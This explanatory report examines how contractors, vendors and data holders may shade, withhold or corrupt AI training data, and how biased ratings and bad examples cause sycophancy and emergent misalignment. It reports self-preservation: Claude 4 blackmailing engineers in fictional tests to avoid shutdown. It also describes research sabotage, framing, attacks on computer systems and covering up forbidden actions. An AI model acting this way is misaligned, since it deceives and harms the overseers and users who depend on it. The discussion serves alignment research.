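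Secrecy about the client makes it harder for a contractor to build a reputation. Her contract forbids her to describe the project in any detail, so a lawyer who writes excellent rubrics can't show them to another vendor and ask for more money. She also has to guess which details matter to the lab. But secrecy may also protect labs from deliberately bad data, because a lawyer who wants to keep AI out of her specialty may not know whether her rubric will train a model, test one or go unused.

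### Spam, chatbots and weak rubrics

One of the worst documented cases came to light in 2025. Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts, supposedly staffed by experts, to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot, according to internal documents that *Inc.* obtained and Futurism described. Many of them were still paid. Submitting gibberish is deliberate, but the obvious motive is money, since a lawyer trying to protect her profession would submit wrong answers that looked right.

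Chatbot-written work is the best-documented problem of 2026. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said vendors had dismissed people for using AI. One of them said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

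These contractors seem to have taken shortcuts. One, who shared what looked like a termination letter, told Cox they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work. A retail expert at Mercor had her target time cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracker, asked chatbots for questions that would defeat an AI model, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. She knew she was breaking the rules and hid it, so this was shading. But time pressure explains it without any wish to make the model worse, and she might well have done the work herself if she had kept her eight hours.

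The crackdown probably catches some honest workers. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion, but a quick and dull human writer could produce all of these. The document also forbids reviewers to tell people why they are under suspicion, because that would help cheaters hide, so innocent workers can't learn what to change.

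There is less public evidence on careless rubrics, but experiments show how much a bad rubric can reduce accuracy. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used a rubric to choose the better of two answers. They were right 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61 percent with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, when guessing would have scored 50. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83 to 54 percent with the same change. A contractor who edited a chatbot's draft would probably produce a better rubric than these, but one who submitted it unread could give the lab a rubric that leaves judges little more accurate than guessing.

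A poor rubric can be worse than none. *C2* (2026) tested two AI judges. One was right 50.3 percent of the time with no rubric, 58.5 percent with good rubrics and 39.6 percent with poor ones. For the other, the figures were 61.0, 74.7 and 49.3 percent. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because GPT-5 sorted the rubrics into good and poor partly by how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, so a rubric that favoured the wrong answer would tend to be classed as poor.

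None of these experiments shows why a human would write a poor rubric. A lawyer might have rushed it, copied it from an earlier task, or followed instructions she didn't understand. To find out, a vendor could give some writers more time and others clearer instructions, and see whose rubrics improved.

### Experts who fear replacement

The clearest confession of sabotage comes from an anonymous contractor who had trained models for several companies and told Cox of sometimes choosing the worst answer to sabotage the training. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) reproduces the full quotation, in which the contractor doubts that it makes much difference but says "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". The contractor recalled feeling guilty about the work at first, but the quoted remarks don't mention a fear of being replaced. The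 contractor also described choosing at random and paying no attention, which could just as easily have come from boredom. Cox doesn't say whether the contractor was an expert in any field.

Many experts worry that AI will replace them but continue to train it. The Reuters Institute interviewed four journalists, including Khaleda Khan, who corrected the chatbot Grok's mistakes for six months and wondered whether she was building something that would replace her. Darius Osborne, who labelled AI-generated videos for Meta, often thought the same. Neither reported doing worse work because of this worry, though people who give their names to a reporter are unlikely to admit to sabotage.

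Interviews with anonymous workers are better evidence. The reporter who followed Katya spoke to more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms. They admitted to using chatbots and dodging the tracking software, either of which could have got them fired, so some would probably have mentioned holding back their knowledge if it were common. But leaving something out of a rubric is much less memorable than tricking a tracker, and a lawyer may not even think of it as cheating.

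The silence fits the earlier free-rider calculation, in which most professionals had too little at stake to risk shading their work. Specialists with rare knowledge had more at stake, but hardly anyone has interviewed them about shading.

### Work that belongs to a former employer

Some contractors hold back because they promised a former employer or client confidentiality. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake were asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs, after removing confidential and personal details. A consultant's old slides usually belong to the firm that employed her or to its client, and her duty to keep their secrets generally continues after she leaves.

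The contractor has to decide what counts as confidential, and the vendor can't check her decision without seeing the original. Deleting a client's name is easy, but if the slides explain how the client sets its prices, the method itself may be the secret, and removing it could leave nothing worth learning from. A careless consultant would therefore send a more detailed file than an honest one, and a lab that pays more for detail rewards people for breaking their promises to clients.

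To the lab, the thin file looks just like selective disclosure. But the honest consultant would send more if her former employer agreed, not if the lab offered a higher fee. Vendors can avoid the problem by having experts invent companies, as Mercor did with its 256 professionals, because the law usually lets people use the general skills they learned in a job. However, an invented bank could still reveal a trade secret if its credit rules happen to match those of the expert's last employer.

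### Vendors with rival customers

A vendor has its own reasons to skimp. In the lease example, skipping the review would save it $90 a task, or $90,000 on the whole order. It would gain nothing if the lab noticed and switched vendors, which labs can easily do. Handshake itself describes data labelling as a commodity service with low switching costs, according to Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*. The threat of losing a customer should keep vendors fairly careful about faults that a lab can detect, but it does much less to prevent faults that show up only after several vendors' data has gone into the same model.

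Vendors also learn a lot about their customers. When a lab orders questions about leases, the vendor learns that the lab's model is bad at leases. Labs send vendors unreleased prompts, tests and product plans too. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, other labs had reason to worry that a competitor would see this material. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, and OpenAI wound down its work with Scale soon afterwards. Sacra attributes the departures mainly to the sensitivity of customers' data and does not suggest that Scale's work had become worse.

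A vendor can accidentally expose its customers' secrets. Scale kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. *Business Insider* found 85 of these documents, including at least seven confidential Google manuals. The theft from Mercor reportedly exposed rubrics and ratings made for several competing labs at once. A lab that fears such leaks may tell contractors less about what it wants, which lowers the quality of their work.

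Vendors may also be tempted to resell data they sold as exclusive. A vendor that keeps the rights to a set of tasks can sell it to every lab, but then the labs that buy it gain no advantage over one another. The two founders quoted earlier estimate that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so an honest vendor earns more by sharing only if it finds at least five or six buyers. Only about half a dozen companies buy this kind of data in bulk, so it would have to sell to nearly all of them. A dishonest vendor could charge one lab the exclusive price and then sell a lightly reworded copy to another. The first lab might notice only if a competitor's model improved suspiciously fast at the same tasks.

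### Gold tasks

A gold task lets a vendor measure a worker's errors. Suppose the vendor mixes 20 of them into each worker's ordinary tasks, and that an honest worker has a 10 percent chance of getting each one wrong, while a shader has a 20 percent chance. If *p* is a worker's error rate, the chance of exactly *k* errors is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 5 to 20 gives the expected share of workers with that error rate who would be flagged if the vendor flagged anyone with five or more errors.

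| Gold tasks | Errors needed for a flag | Honest workers flagged | Shaders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 13% | 59% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 1% | 20% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

With a limit of five errors, the vendor wrongly flags about 4 percent of honest workers and catches about 37 percent of shaders. If 100 of its 1,000 contractors are shaders, it will flag about 37 of them along with 39 honest people, because honest workers are far more numerous. Firing everyone flagged would therefore be a mistake. If the vendor instead gives those 76 people another 20 gold tasks, about 14 shaders and only two honest workers should fail again.

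With 100 gold tasks per worker, the vendor would catch most shaders at the start. This is cheap if each task takes a minute. If each takes three hours, they would take 300 hours and cost $25,800 per worker at the average rate Mercor claims, $86 an hour. Many projects would end before a contractor had finished the gold tasks.

The gold tasks must also be hard to recognise. A shader who can spot half of the 20 gold tasks, and takes as much care over those as an honest worker would, has only about a 17 percent chance of making five errors. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good gold tasks have almost certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In experiments on the survey website Prolific, such gold tasks revealed more about how people were working than the usual attention checks, in which participants are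 told to pick a particular answer. This makes sense because someone can read carefully enough to pass an attention check without thinking about which answer is better.

Liu and colleagues also show that testing works less well when workers adjust to it. They model a company that pays a basic wage, plus a bonus to workers who do well enough on the gold tasks. If workers' error rates were fixed, the chance of confusing a good worker with a bad one would fall exponentially as the company added gold tasks. But workers who know about the bonus can choose to be just good enough to earn it. The company's shortfall from the ideal then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold tasks. If this held exactly for small numbers, a company with 20 gold tasks would need about 59 to halve the shortfall.

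AI assistance also makes it harder to spot workers who don't check their answers. If a chatbot's drafts are right 95 percent of the time, a worker who approves them all unread has a 5 percent error rate, lower than that of the honest worker in the table. The vendor could catch workers who do this by planting wrong drafts among the gold tasks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes ways to monitor and pay workers for AI-assisted labelling, and warns that such schemes affect what workers earn and should come with fair wages and clear policies.

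### Second opinions

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the vendor can give the same task to several people and take the majority answer. If three honest workers each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If three workers shade their work, deliberately getting 20 percent wrong, the majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, about as often as one honest worker. A lab can therefore offset moderate shading at three times the cost.

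*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used this method, with three people who had degrees in the relevant subject judging each comparison. It paid 46 contractors $35 an hour for 933 reviews in all. A separate team could exclude reviewers who failed attention checks or rarely agreed with others, and it excluded one. Including that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 percent.

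The vendor can also base pay on how often workers agree with each other, a method economists call peer prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains the underlying idea, that an honest, informative answer helps predict what other people will say. Paying for agreement alone doesn't work, because workers could all tick the same box every time. One solution is to take the rate of agreement on the same task, subtract the rate on unrelated tasks, and pay for the difference. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each right half the time, and the bonus is $100 times the difference. People who always tick the same box agree 100 percent of the time on both measures and earn nothing. Two honest workers who each make errors 10 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of shared tasks and 50 percent of unrelated ones, so each earns $32. A shader paired with an honest worker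 agrees on 74 percent of shared tasks and earns $24.

Contractors who all copy the same chatbot would earn the most, at $50 each. They would agree on every shared task and half of the unrelated ones. Peer prediction could therefore encourage the cheating that vendors most often report, unless another check catches it.

Paying reviewers to agree can also penalize those who notice what others miss. Suppose one reviewer in five notices a subtle flaw in an answer, and the vendor pays $10 for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Reporting the flaw earns $2 on average, and keeping quiet earns $8. The Bayesian truth serum, one of the older methods listed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is meant to correct this by asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of others' answers. If reviewers predict that 10 percent will report a flaw and 20 percent do,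 those who reported it earn a bonus because their answer was more common than expected, even though most reviewers disagreed.

These methods usually guarantee only that honesty gives the best average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that people often care about something other than their average score. For example, a contractor who will lose the project if her score falls below a cutoff wants the best chance of clearing it, and a dishonest strategy might give her that. They look for scoring rules under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. They found that no existing method guarantees this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when each worker has only two possible observations, such as "good" and "bad", far fewer than a forty-item rubric allows.

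### Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters may care more about what the model learns than about their pay. Suppose a lab asks five doctors how cautious a medical chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average of their answers. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5. The most cautious doctor can raise the average to 5.6 by answering 10 instead of 7. If the lab uses the median, the middle answer, the result stays at 5 even if she exaggerates.

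Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Median-of-MLEs, which estimates each rater's preferences separately and then takes a median instead of pooling everyone's answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the method as approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters gain little by misreporting. The paper itself focuses on random dictatorship, in which the system follows one rater chosen by chance. Raters have no reason to lie under that rule, because whoever is chosen gets what she asked for. But the rule can also impose one person's unusual views on everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes a similar trade-off for strategyproof training in general, between honest reports and the quality of the final model.

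These methods suit raters who disagree about how a model should behave, but they were not designed for a lawyer who wants the model to be bad at law. A median would limit the damage from a few such lawyers, but if most of the lawyers on a project skewed their ratings the same way, the median would shift too.

### Honest disagreement and missing insights

Shading is hardest to detect where careful experts often disagree. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs that the researchers had made to differ in quality. When two annotators judged different examples of the same kind of comparison, they either both favoured the better output or both favoured the worse one 55.3 percent of the time. That is roughly the rate expected if each picked the better output two-thirds of the time.

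Liu and colleagues model a shader as someone who judges carefully some of the time and guesses the rest. In the earlier example, a shader with a 20 percent error rate would be guessing on a quarter of two-choice tasks. If an honest rater disagrees with the official answer on a third of gold tasks, the same amount of guessing raises the error rate only from 33.3 to 37.5 percent. To keep wrongful accusations at about 4 percent, the vendor would have to flag only people with eleven or more errors out of 20, and would catch about 8 percent of shaders instead of 37.

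The usual training method also hides the reasons for disagreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers, and their choices train a system that scores new answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that this method treats disagreement as random noise around one fixed preference. The data typically records the question, the answers and the choice, and often the time. A choice Katya made while struggling to stay awake would look the same as one from someone who picked the worse answer on purpose.

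A written rubric gives a checker more to examine. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) planted known defects in experts' rubrics, one at a time, and identified each defect from measurements of the rubric alone. A vendor could use this method to find rushed work without paying a second expert, but real rubrics often have several subtler faults at once.

But a rubric can be clear, correct and well organised without containing the best thing its author knows. Suppose the lawyer in the lease example lists twelve sound criteria and leaves out a thirteenth, about a trap she discovered by losing a case. She would pass any gold task that didn't depend on the trap, and the reviewer would find no mistakes. If only one lawyer in 20 knows about the trap, giving the task to two more lawyers would have about a 10 percent chance of including another who knows it,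 and that lawyer might leave it out as well.

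## What missing data does to alignment

When a lawyer leaves a trap out of her rubric for reviewing leases, the model becomes slightly worse at reading them. Missing data can also affect *alignment*, which is how far a model acts as people intend. For example, the model might learn to reassure a client when a careful lawyer would have told him not to sign. No published study has traced a model's misalignment to a supplier withholding data. Researchers have measured how skewed ratings and bad examples change a model's behaviour, but they chose or made the data themselves. The claim that suppliers' withholding does similar damage is an inference from those experiments.

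### What outsiders know

A lab can write a rule such as "be honest with patients" on its own, but it needs outsiders to show how such rules apply in awkward cases. A cancer doctor judges how much to tell a patient who keeps changing the subject, and a bank's hardship officer judges when to ignore the repayment schedule. Their files usually record the decision but not the reasons. Clients pay for this judgment, which gives professionals one motive to keep it private. A doctor may also worry that a frank explanation ("I skip the scan if the patient looks well") would help the other side in court after a bad outcome.

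Fear of liability is probably strongest among holders of error records. Hospitals, airlines and banks keep reports of mistakes and of near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. A lab could learn from these reports about failures that nobody would think to invent. But a near-miss report also proves the organisation knew about a danger, so an injured person's lawyer would want it after the next accident. Suppose a hospital thinks sharing its reports carries a 1 percent chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit it would otherwise win. That risk costs it $50,000 on average, and a lab's promise not to compete would not reduce it.

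Businesses that use AI have similar records of its mistakes. If a shop's chatbot promised customers refunds they weren't owed, the transcripts would help the chatbot's maker fix it, but they would also help those customers claim the refunds.

Therapists, crisis lines and lawyers hear what people say when they expect privacy. Most have a duty not to share it, and clients would confide less if it were shared. Even the professionals in Song and colleagues' experiment, who had no such duty, released conversations less often than written answers. Labs have many chats in which users tell an AI about their troubles, but these show only what people ask for, not what a good counsellor would have answered.

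Some groups also rarely rate answers for AI companies. They may distrust the companies or find the pay too low, but often nobody has asked them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), how much their absence matters depends on what the ratings are for. If raters only apply the lab's standards, other people can do the job. If the ratings are meant to show what the public wants, a missing group makes them inaccurate. And if raters have a right to help decide how the model behaves, the missing group has no part in that decision.

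### When holders keep back the exceptions

Suppose several hospitals have records of 1,000 patients who came in with a severe headache. The usual rule is to send such patients home with painkillers, but 100 of these patients were exceptions who needed a scan at once. The hospitals release 90 percent of the ordinary cases but only 30 percent of the exceptions, because doctors got some of the exceptions wrong. A warning sign appears in 80 percent of the exceptions and 10 percent of the ordinary cases.

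| | All cases | Released cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 900 | 810 |
| Exceptions | 100 | 30 |
| Exceptions as a share of the total | 10% | 3.6% |
| Chance that a patient with the warning sign is an exception | 47% | 23% |

If doctors order a scan whenever the chance of an exception is at least 30 percent, a model trained on all the cases would recommend a scan for everyone with the warning sign and miss 20 of the 100 exceptions. A model trained only on the released cases would never recommend a scan and would miss all 100.

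A test made from the released cases would not reveal the problem, because the model would give the wrong advice in only 3.6 percent of them. Its estimates would also look accurate, since 23 percent of the test patients with the warning sign really would be exceptions. At a hospital that treats everyone who walks in, the model would be wrong 10 percent of the time.

Missing data can skew a model's conduct in the same way. If the exceptions that suppliers withhold are cases in which a support worker should stop and call a supervisor, a model trained on the remaining cases may learn to carry on alone. Reputable news sites skew web text in a similar way when they refuse access, though a lab can at least see which sites are missing.

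A lab that knew the release rates could correct for them by counting each released exception three times, which would bring exceptions back to 10 percent of the total. This works only if the released exceptions are typical. If the hospitals released only the ones that ended well, the model would learn that missing an exception does little harm, and the extra weight would make this error worse. Rare kinds of exception may also be missing entirely. If the 100 exceptions came in 20 kinds with five cases each, and the hospitals withheld 70 percent at random, each kind would have about a 17 percent chance of being left out. The lab would probably receive no cases of three or four kinds, so it couldn't correct for those by reweighting.

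A small test from a source that released everything would be more useful than a large one from the same hospitals. Among 200 consecutive patients at one hospital, a lab should find about 20 exceptions, whereas the released data would lead it to expect seven.

### How a small bias grows in training

A *reward model* learns from raters' choices how to score new answers, so a bias in a few thousand ratings can affect its scores for millions of answers that no human rater saw.

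Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for sycophancy, the habit of telling users that their mistaken beliefs are right. In the standard method, if raters choose one answer over another with probability *P*, the reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher by ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). Training then multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by *e* to the power of *β* times that gap, where *β* measures how hard the training pushes for high scores rather than keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

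Suppose a model initially agrees with users' mistakes 20 percent of the time, and raters choose the agreeable answer over the correct one in 60 percent of comparisons. Each unit of *β* then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 60/40, or 1.5.

| Training pressure (*β*) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong habit in the model. The effect is much smaller if the model rarely agrees with mistakes at the start. If it agreed with only 1 percent of them, the same bias would raise that to about 7 percent at a pressure of 5. The example assumes that all agreeable answers get one score and all correct answers get another. Actual scores vary, and a few correct answers with very high scores could reverse the result.

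Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeable answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a biased reward model changes behaviour, but it doesn't establish where the bias came from, because the researchers did not study the people whose ratings trained those reward models.

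They suspect the bias is worse when the same person writes a question and rates the answers, since he may believe the mistake in his own question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a lab that saves money by having one expert do both jobs would get a more sycophantic model, even if the expert is honest and careful.

### Careless ratings and skewed ones

Careless, random ratings do less harm than consistently biased ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models on a public set of ratings after replacing some or all of them with random ones. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent when half the ratings were random, and to 53.2 percent, close to guessing, when all of them were.

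Suppose honest raters choose the better of two answers 80 percent of the time. If half of all ratings are random, the better answer still wins 65 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer it, but more weakly. For the model to learn to prefer the worse answer, more than 37.5 percent of raters would have to choose that answer every time. But if honest raters favour the better answer only 55 percent of the time, just over 9 percent would be enough. A few experts who skew their ratings in the same direction could therefore do the most damage on hard questions that divide honest experts, which are also the questions where a lab most needs their help.

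Real carelessness is often less random than in that experiment. For example, a tired rater might always pick the longer answer, which would train the reward model to favour length. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found doubtful ratings in preference data whatever their source, and warns that reward models tend to memorise such errors, which later training amplifies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that working conditions distort many ratings in the same way. If a vendor's deadline exhausts everyone on a project, asking three raters instead of one won't cancel out their errors.

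*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that under existing methods of combining diverse preferences, a single rater who misreports hers can make the result arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The proof uses a rater who disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates her views about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The methods therefore have no built-in protection against misreporting, but a contractor would need to know a good deal about the lab's training to find such a feature.

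A rubric can pass a gap on to the trained model even when no reward model is used. If the lawyer's rubric has twelve criteria and omits the trap, an answer earns full marks whether or not it warns the client. If one of the criteria rewards brevity, training will discourage the warning. The model would then get a perfect score on a test graded with the same rubric.

### Bad examples

Experts also write ideal answers for models to imitate, and bad answers can have surprisingly wide effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was trained on wrong advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, it became misaligned on questions far outside that field. Some of the wrong answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, while others were technical and plausible. The plausible ones caused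 slightly more misalignment, which is worrying because they are harder for a reviewer to catch.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a similar effect in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. More than 95 percent of the model's answers to 44 test questions were aligned before it was trained further on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterward, more than 40 percent were misaligned. The model did worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave bad answers about its view of the world and everyday relationships.

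These experiments come closest so far to showing what shaded expert answers could do, but their data differs from anything a lab is likely to buy. Whole datasets were deliberately filled with wrong answers, whereas a vendor's batch would contain mostly honest work that reviewers had checked. A shaded answer also needn't contain anything false, since an expert can shade it by leaving out her best insight.

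### Whose ratings count

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to questions about gender. Men rated the same answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven small models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points.

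These effects are modest, and an AI model did the scoring, though it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Some groups are also hard to reach. Ali and colleagues tried to recruit a balance of ages and political views but still ended up with too few conservatives and older adults.

The way they handled disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (points) |
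|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority view | 15.8 |
| One rater's view | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The last result may be partly due to a smaller dataset, since raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers and keeping only the unanimous ones left roughly 260 of 1,761. The amount of data can't explain everything, though, because averaging worked much better than majority voting, and both leave one rating per answer. A lab that discards contested cases to clean up its data may therefore be causing itself the same harm that the hospitals caused by withholding exceptions.

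Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, are more willing to discard ratings. They argue that people often have no real opinion about an answer and make one up when asked. They looked for inconsistent raters in two public datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100.

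The two findings are compatible if labs distinguish raters who disagree with others from raters who contradict themselves. Disagreement may reflect a real difference in values, while self-contradiction suggests the rater had no firm view. But a consistency check would not catch a rater who deliberately skews her ratings the same way every time. She would look like someone with a genuine preference, and removing the inconsistent raters would give her more influence.

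### What labs can write for themselves

Labs write much of their alignment material themselves or have their models write it, so they may need outsiders less than all this suggests. The best evidence is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Claude 4, a family of Anthropic models released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

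Anthropic's researchers mostly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model was acting on its own with tools such as email. They suspect that when safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This is the clearest documented case of missing data contributing to misalignment. However, no supplier had withheld data from Anthropic. Anthropic had left the gap itself and could fill it without buying data from anyone.

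To fix the problem, the researchers used Claude to write several kinds of training data and compared the results on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data added | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
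| More dilemmas with better reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a human has the ethical problem and the AI only gives advice, yet they improved the AI's own behaviour as much as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

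Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from other data. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. A lab might use this to compensate for limited outside data, for example by explaining to the model why rare exceptions matter before showing it the few examples the lab has.

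AI can also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten problems, worked on tests the agents had not used, and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents improved their methods by checking them against existing public tests, so they could not work on a failure that nobody had described publicly, such as one that appears only in a hospital's private incident reports.

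Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update, which came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, mentions serious misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

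Kutasov and colleagues' own results partly support Lindsey. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. So only some lab-written material improves behavior in new situations, and to find out which, a lab has to test its models in situations unlike those it trained them on.

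The tests also involved choices that most people would find easy. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so Claude could write good answers without consulting an expert. It would have more trouble with how much to tell the cancer patient who keeps changing the subject, because the constitution gives only general principles and experienced doctors might disagree. Lab-written material can therefore replace outsiders' data more effectively for teaching broad principles than for teaching professional judgment.

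### Testing the missing link

Researchers could test whether withholding makes a model misaligned. They would take a complete set of cases, such as every call to a bank's hardship team over a year, and ask the bank's managers which ones they would release to a lab. They would then train one model on all the calls, a second on the released calls, and a third on a random sample the same size as the released set. They would test all three models on the same unfiltered calls from a later year. If the second model treated customers in difficulty worse than the third, the cause would be the managers' selection rather than the smaller amount of data. A bank could run this experiment on its own computers with an open model, without giving a lab any of the calls.

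## Which contracts and ownership rules would bring more data forward?

An employee may hide what she knows because her employer will own whatever an AI learns from her. In Cullen and colleagues' two-period model, a worker who owned the records of her own work would have no reason to hide anything, but she might earn less than she did before AI. If the workers owned the records together, they would share their knowledge and could earn more.

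### Who owns the records of work

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical skills and work for the same firm. Each produces 10 per period and, without AI, earns 5. An AI trained on either one's records would yield 14 in each of their jobs, and adding the other's records would not improve it.

If Ana and Ben own their records separately, the firm needs Ana's permission to use hers. But if she refuses, it can train the AI on Ben's and still get 14 from both jobs. Her permission creates no gain to split, so she gets nothing. The same goes for Ben.

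They would both reveal what they know anyway. If Ben hid his knowledge, Ana's records would be the only useful ones. A deal with her would be worth 18 to the firm (14 in her job and 4 more in Ben's), and she would get half, or 9. If Ben revealed his knowledge, she would get nothing whatever she did. Revealing therefore can't hurt her and might pay well. Ben has the same incentives, so they both end up with nothing.

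If the workers own the records jointly, a refusal leaves the firm with no workers and no AI. So they split the total of 28 equally with the firm, and each worker gets 7.

| Second period | Ana | Ben | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Separate ownership | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Joint ownership | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The firm might prefer joint ownership to owning the records itself. If it owned them and hiding were free, Ana and Ben would reveal nothing in the first period, and the firm would earn 10 over the two periods, compared with 24 under joint ownership.

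With only two workers, the firm might also pay extra in the first period for a second set of records, because a duplicate weakens both owners' positions later. The economists' proof that separate ownership can leave workers worse off overall therefore assumes at least three workers. It also assumes that their records are perfect substitutes, whereas selling alone works best for people whose knowledge nobody else has. If an AI trained on one person's records yielded 8 per job and one trained on both yielded 14, Ana and Ben would each get 5 under separate ownership, the same as without AI.

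Most workers seem to prefer separate ownership. The 2025 draft reports that about 70 percent of informed participants support it in the text and 64 percent in a chart, compared with 46 percent each for joint ownership and for banning the use of work data in AI. Few would give up much pay for any of these options. Almost 10 percent would take a pay cut of at least a tenth for separate ownership, and 8 percent would for joint ownership. The revised version still favours collective bargaining, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

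Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out disputes within the group. If Ana's records were worth far more than Ben's, she might resent an equal split and try to sell alone. The legal basis for workers' ownership is also unclear, because workers create the records with the firm's equipment and intellectual property. Half of participants in the uninformed group agreed that an employer who pays for work should have the right to records of it, and 14 percent disagreed.

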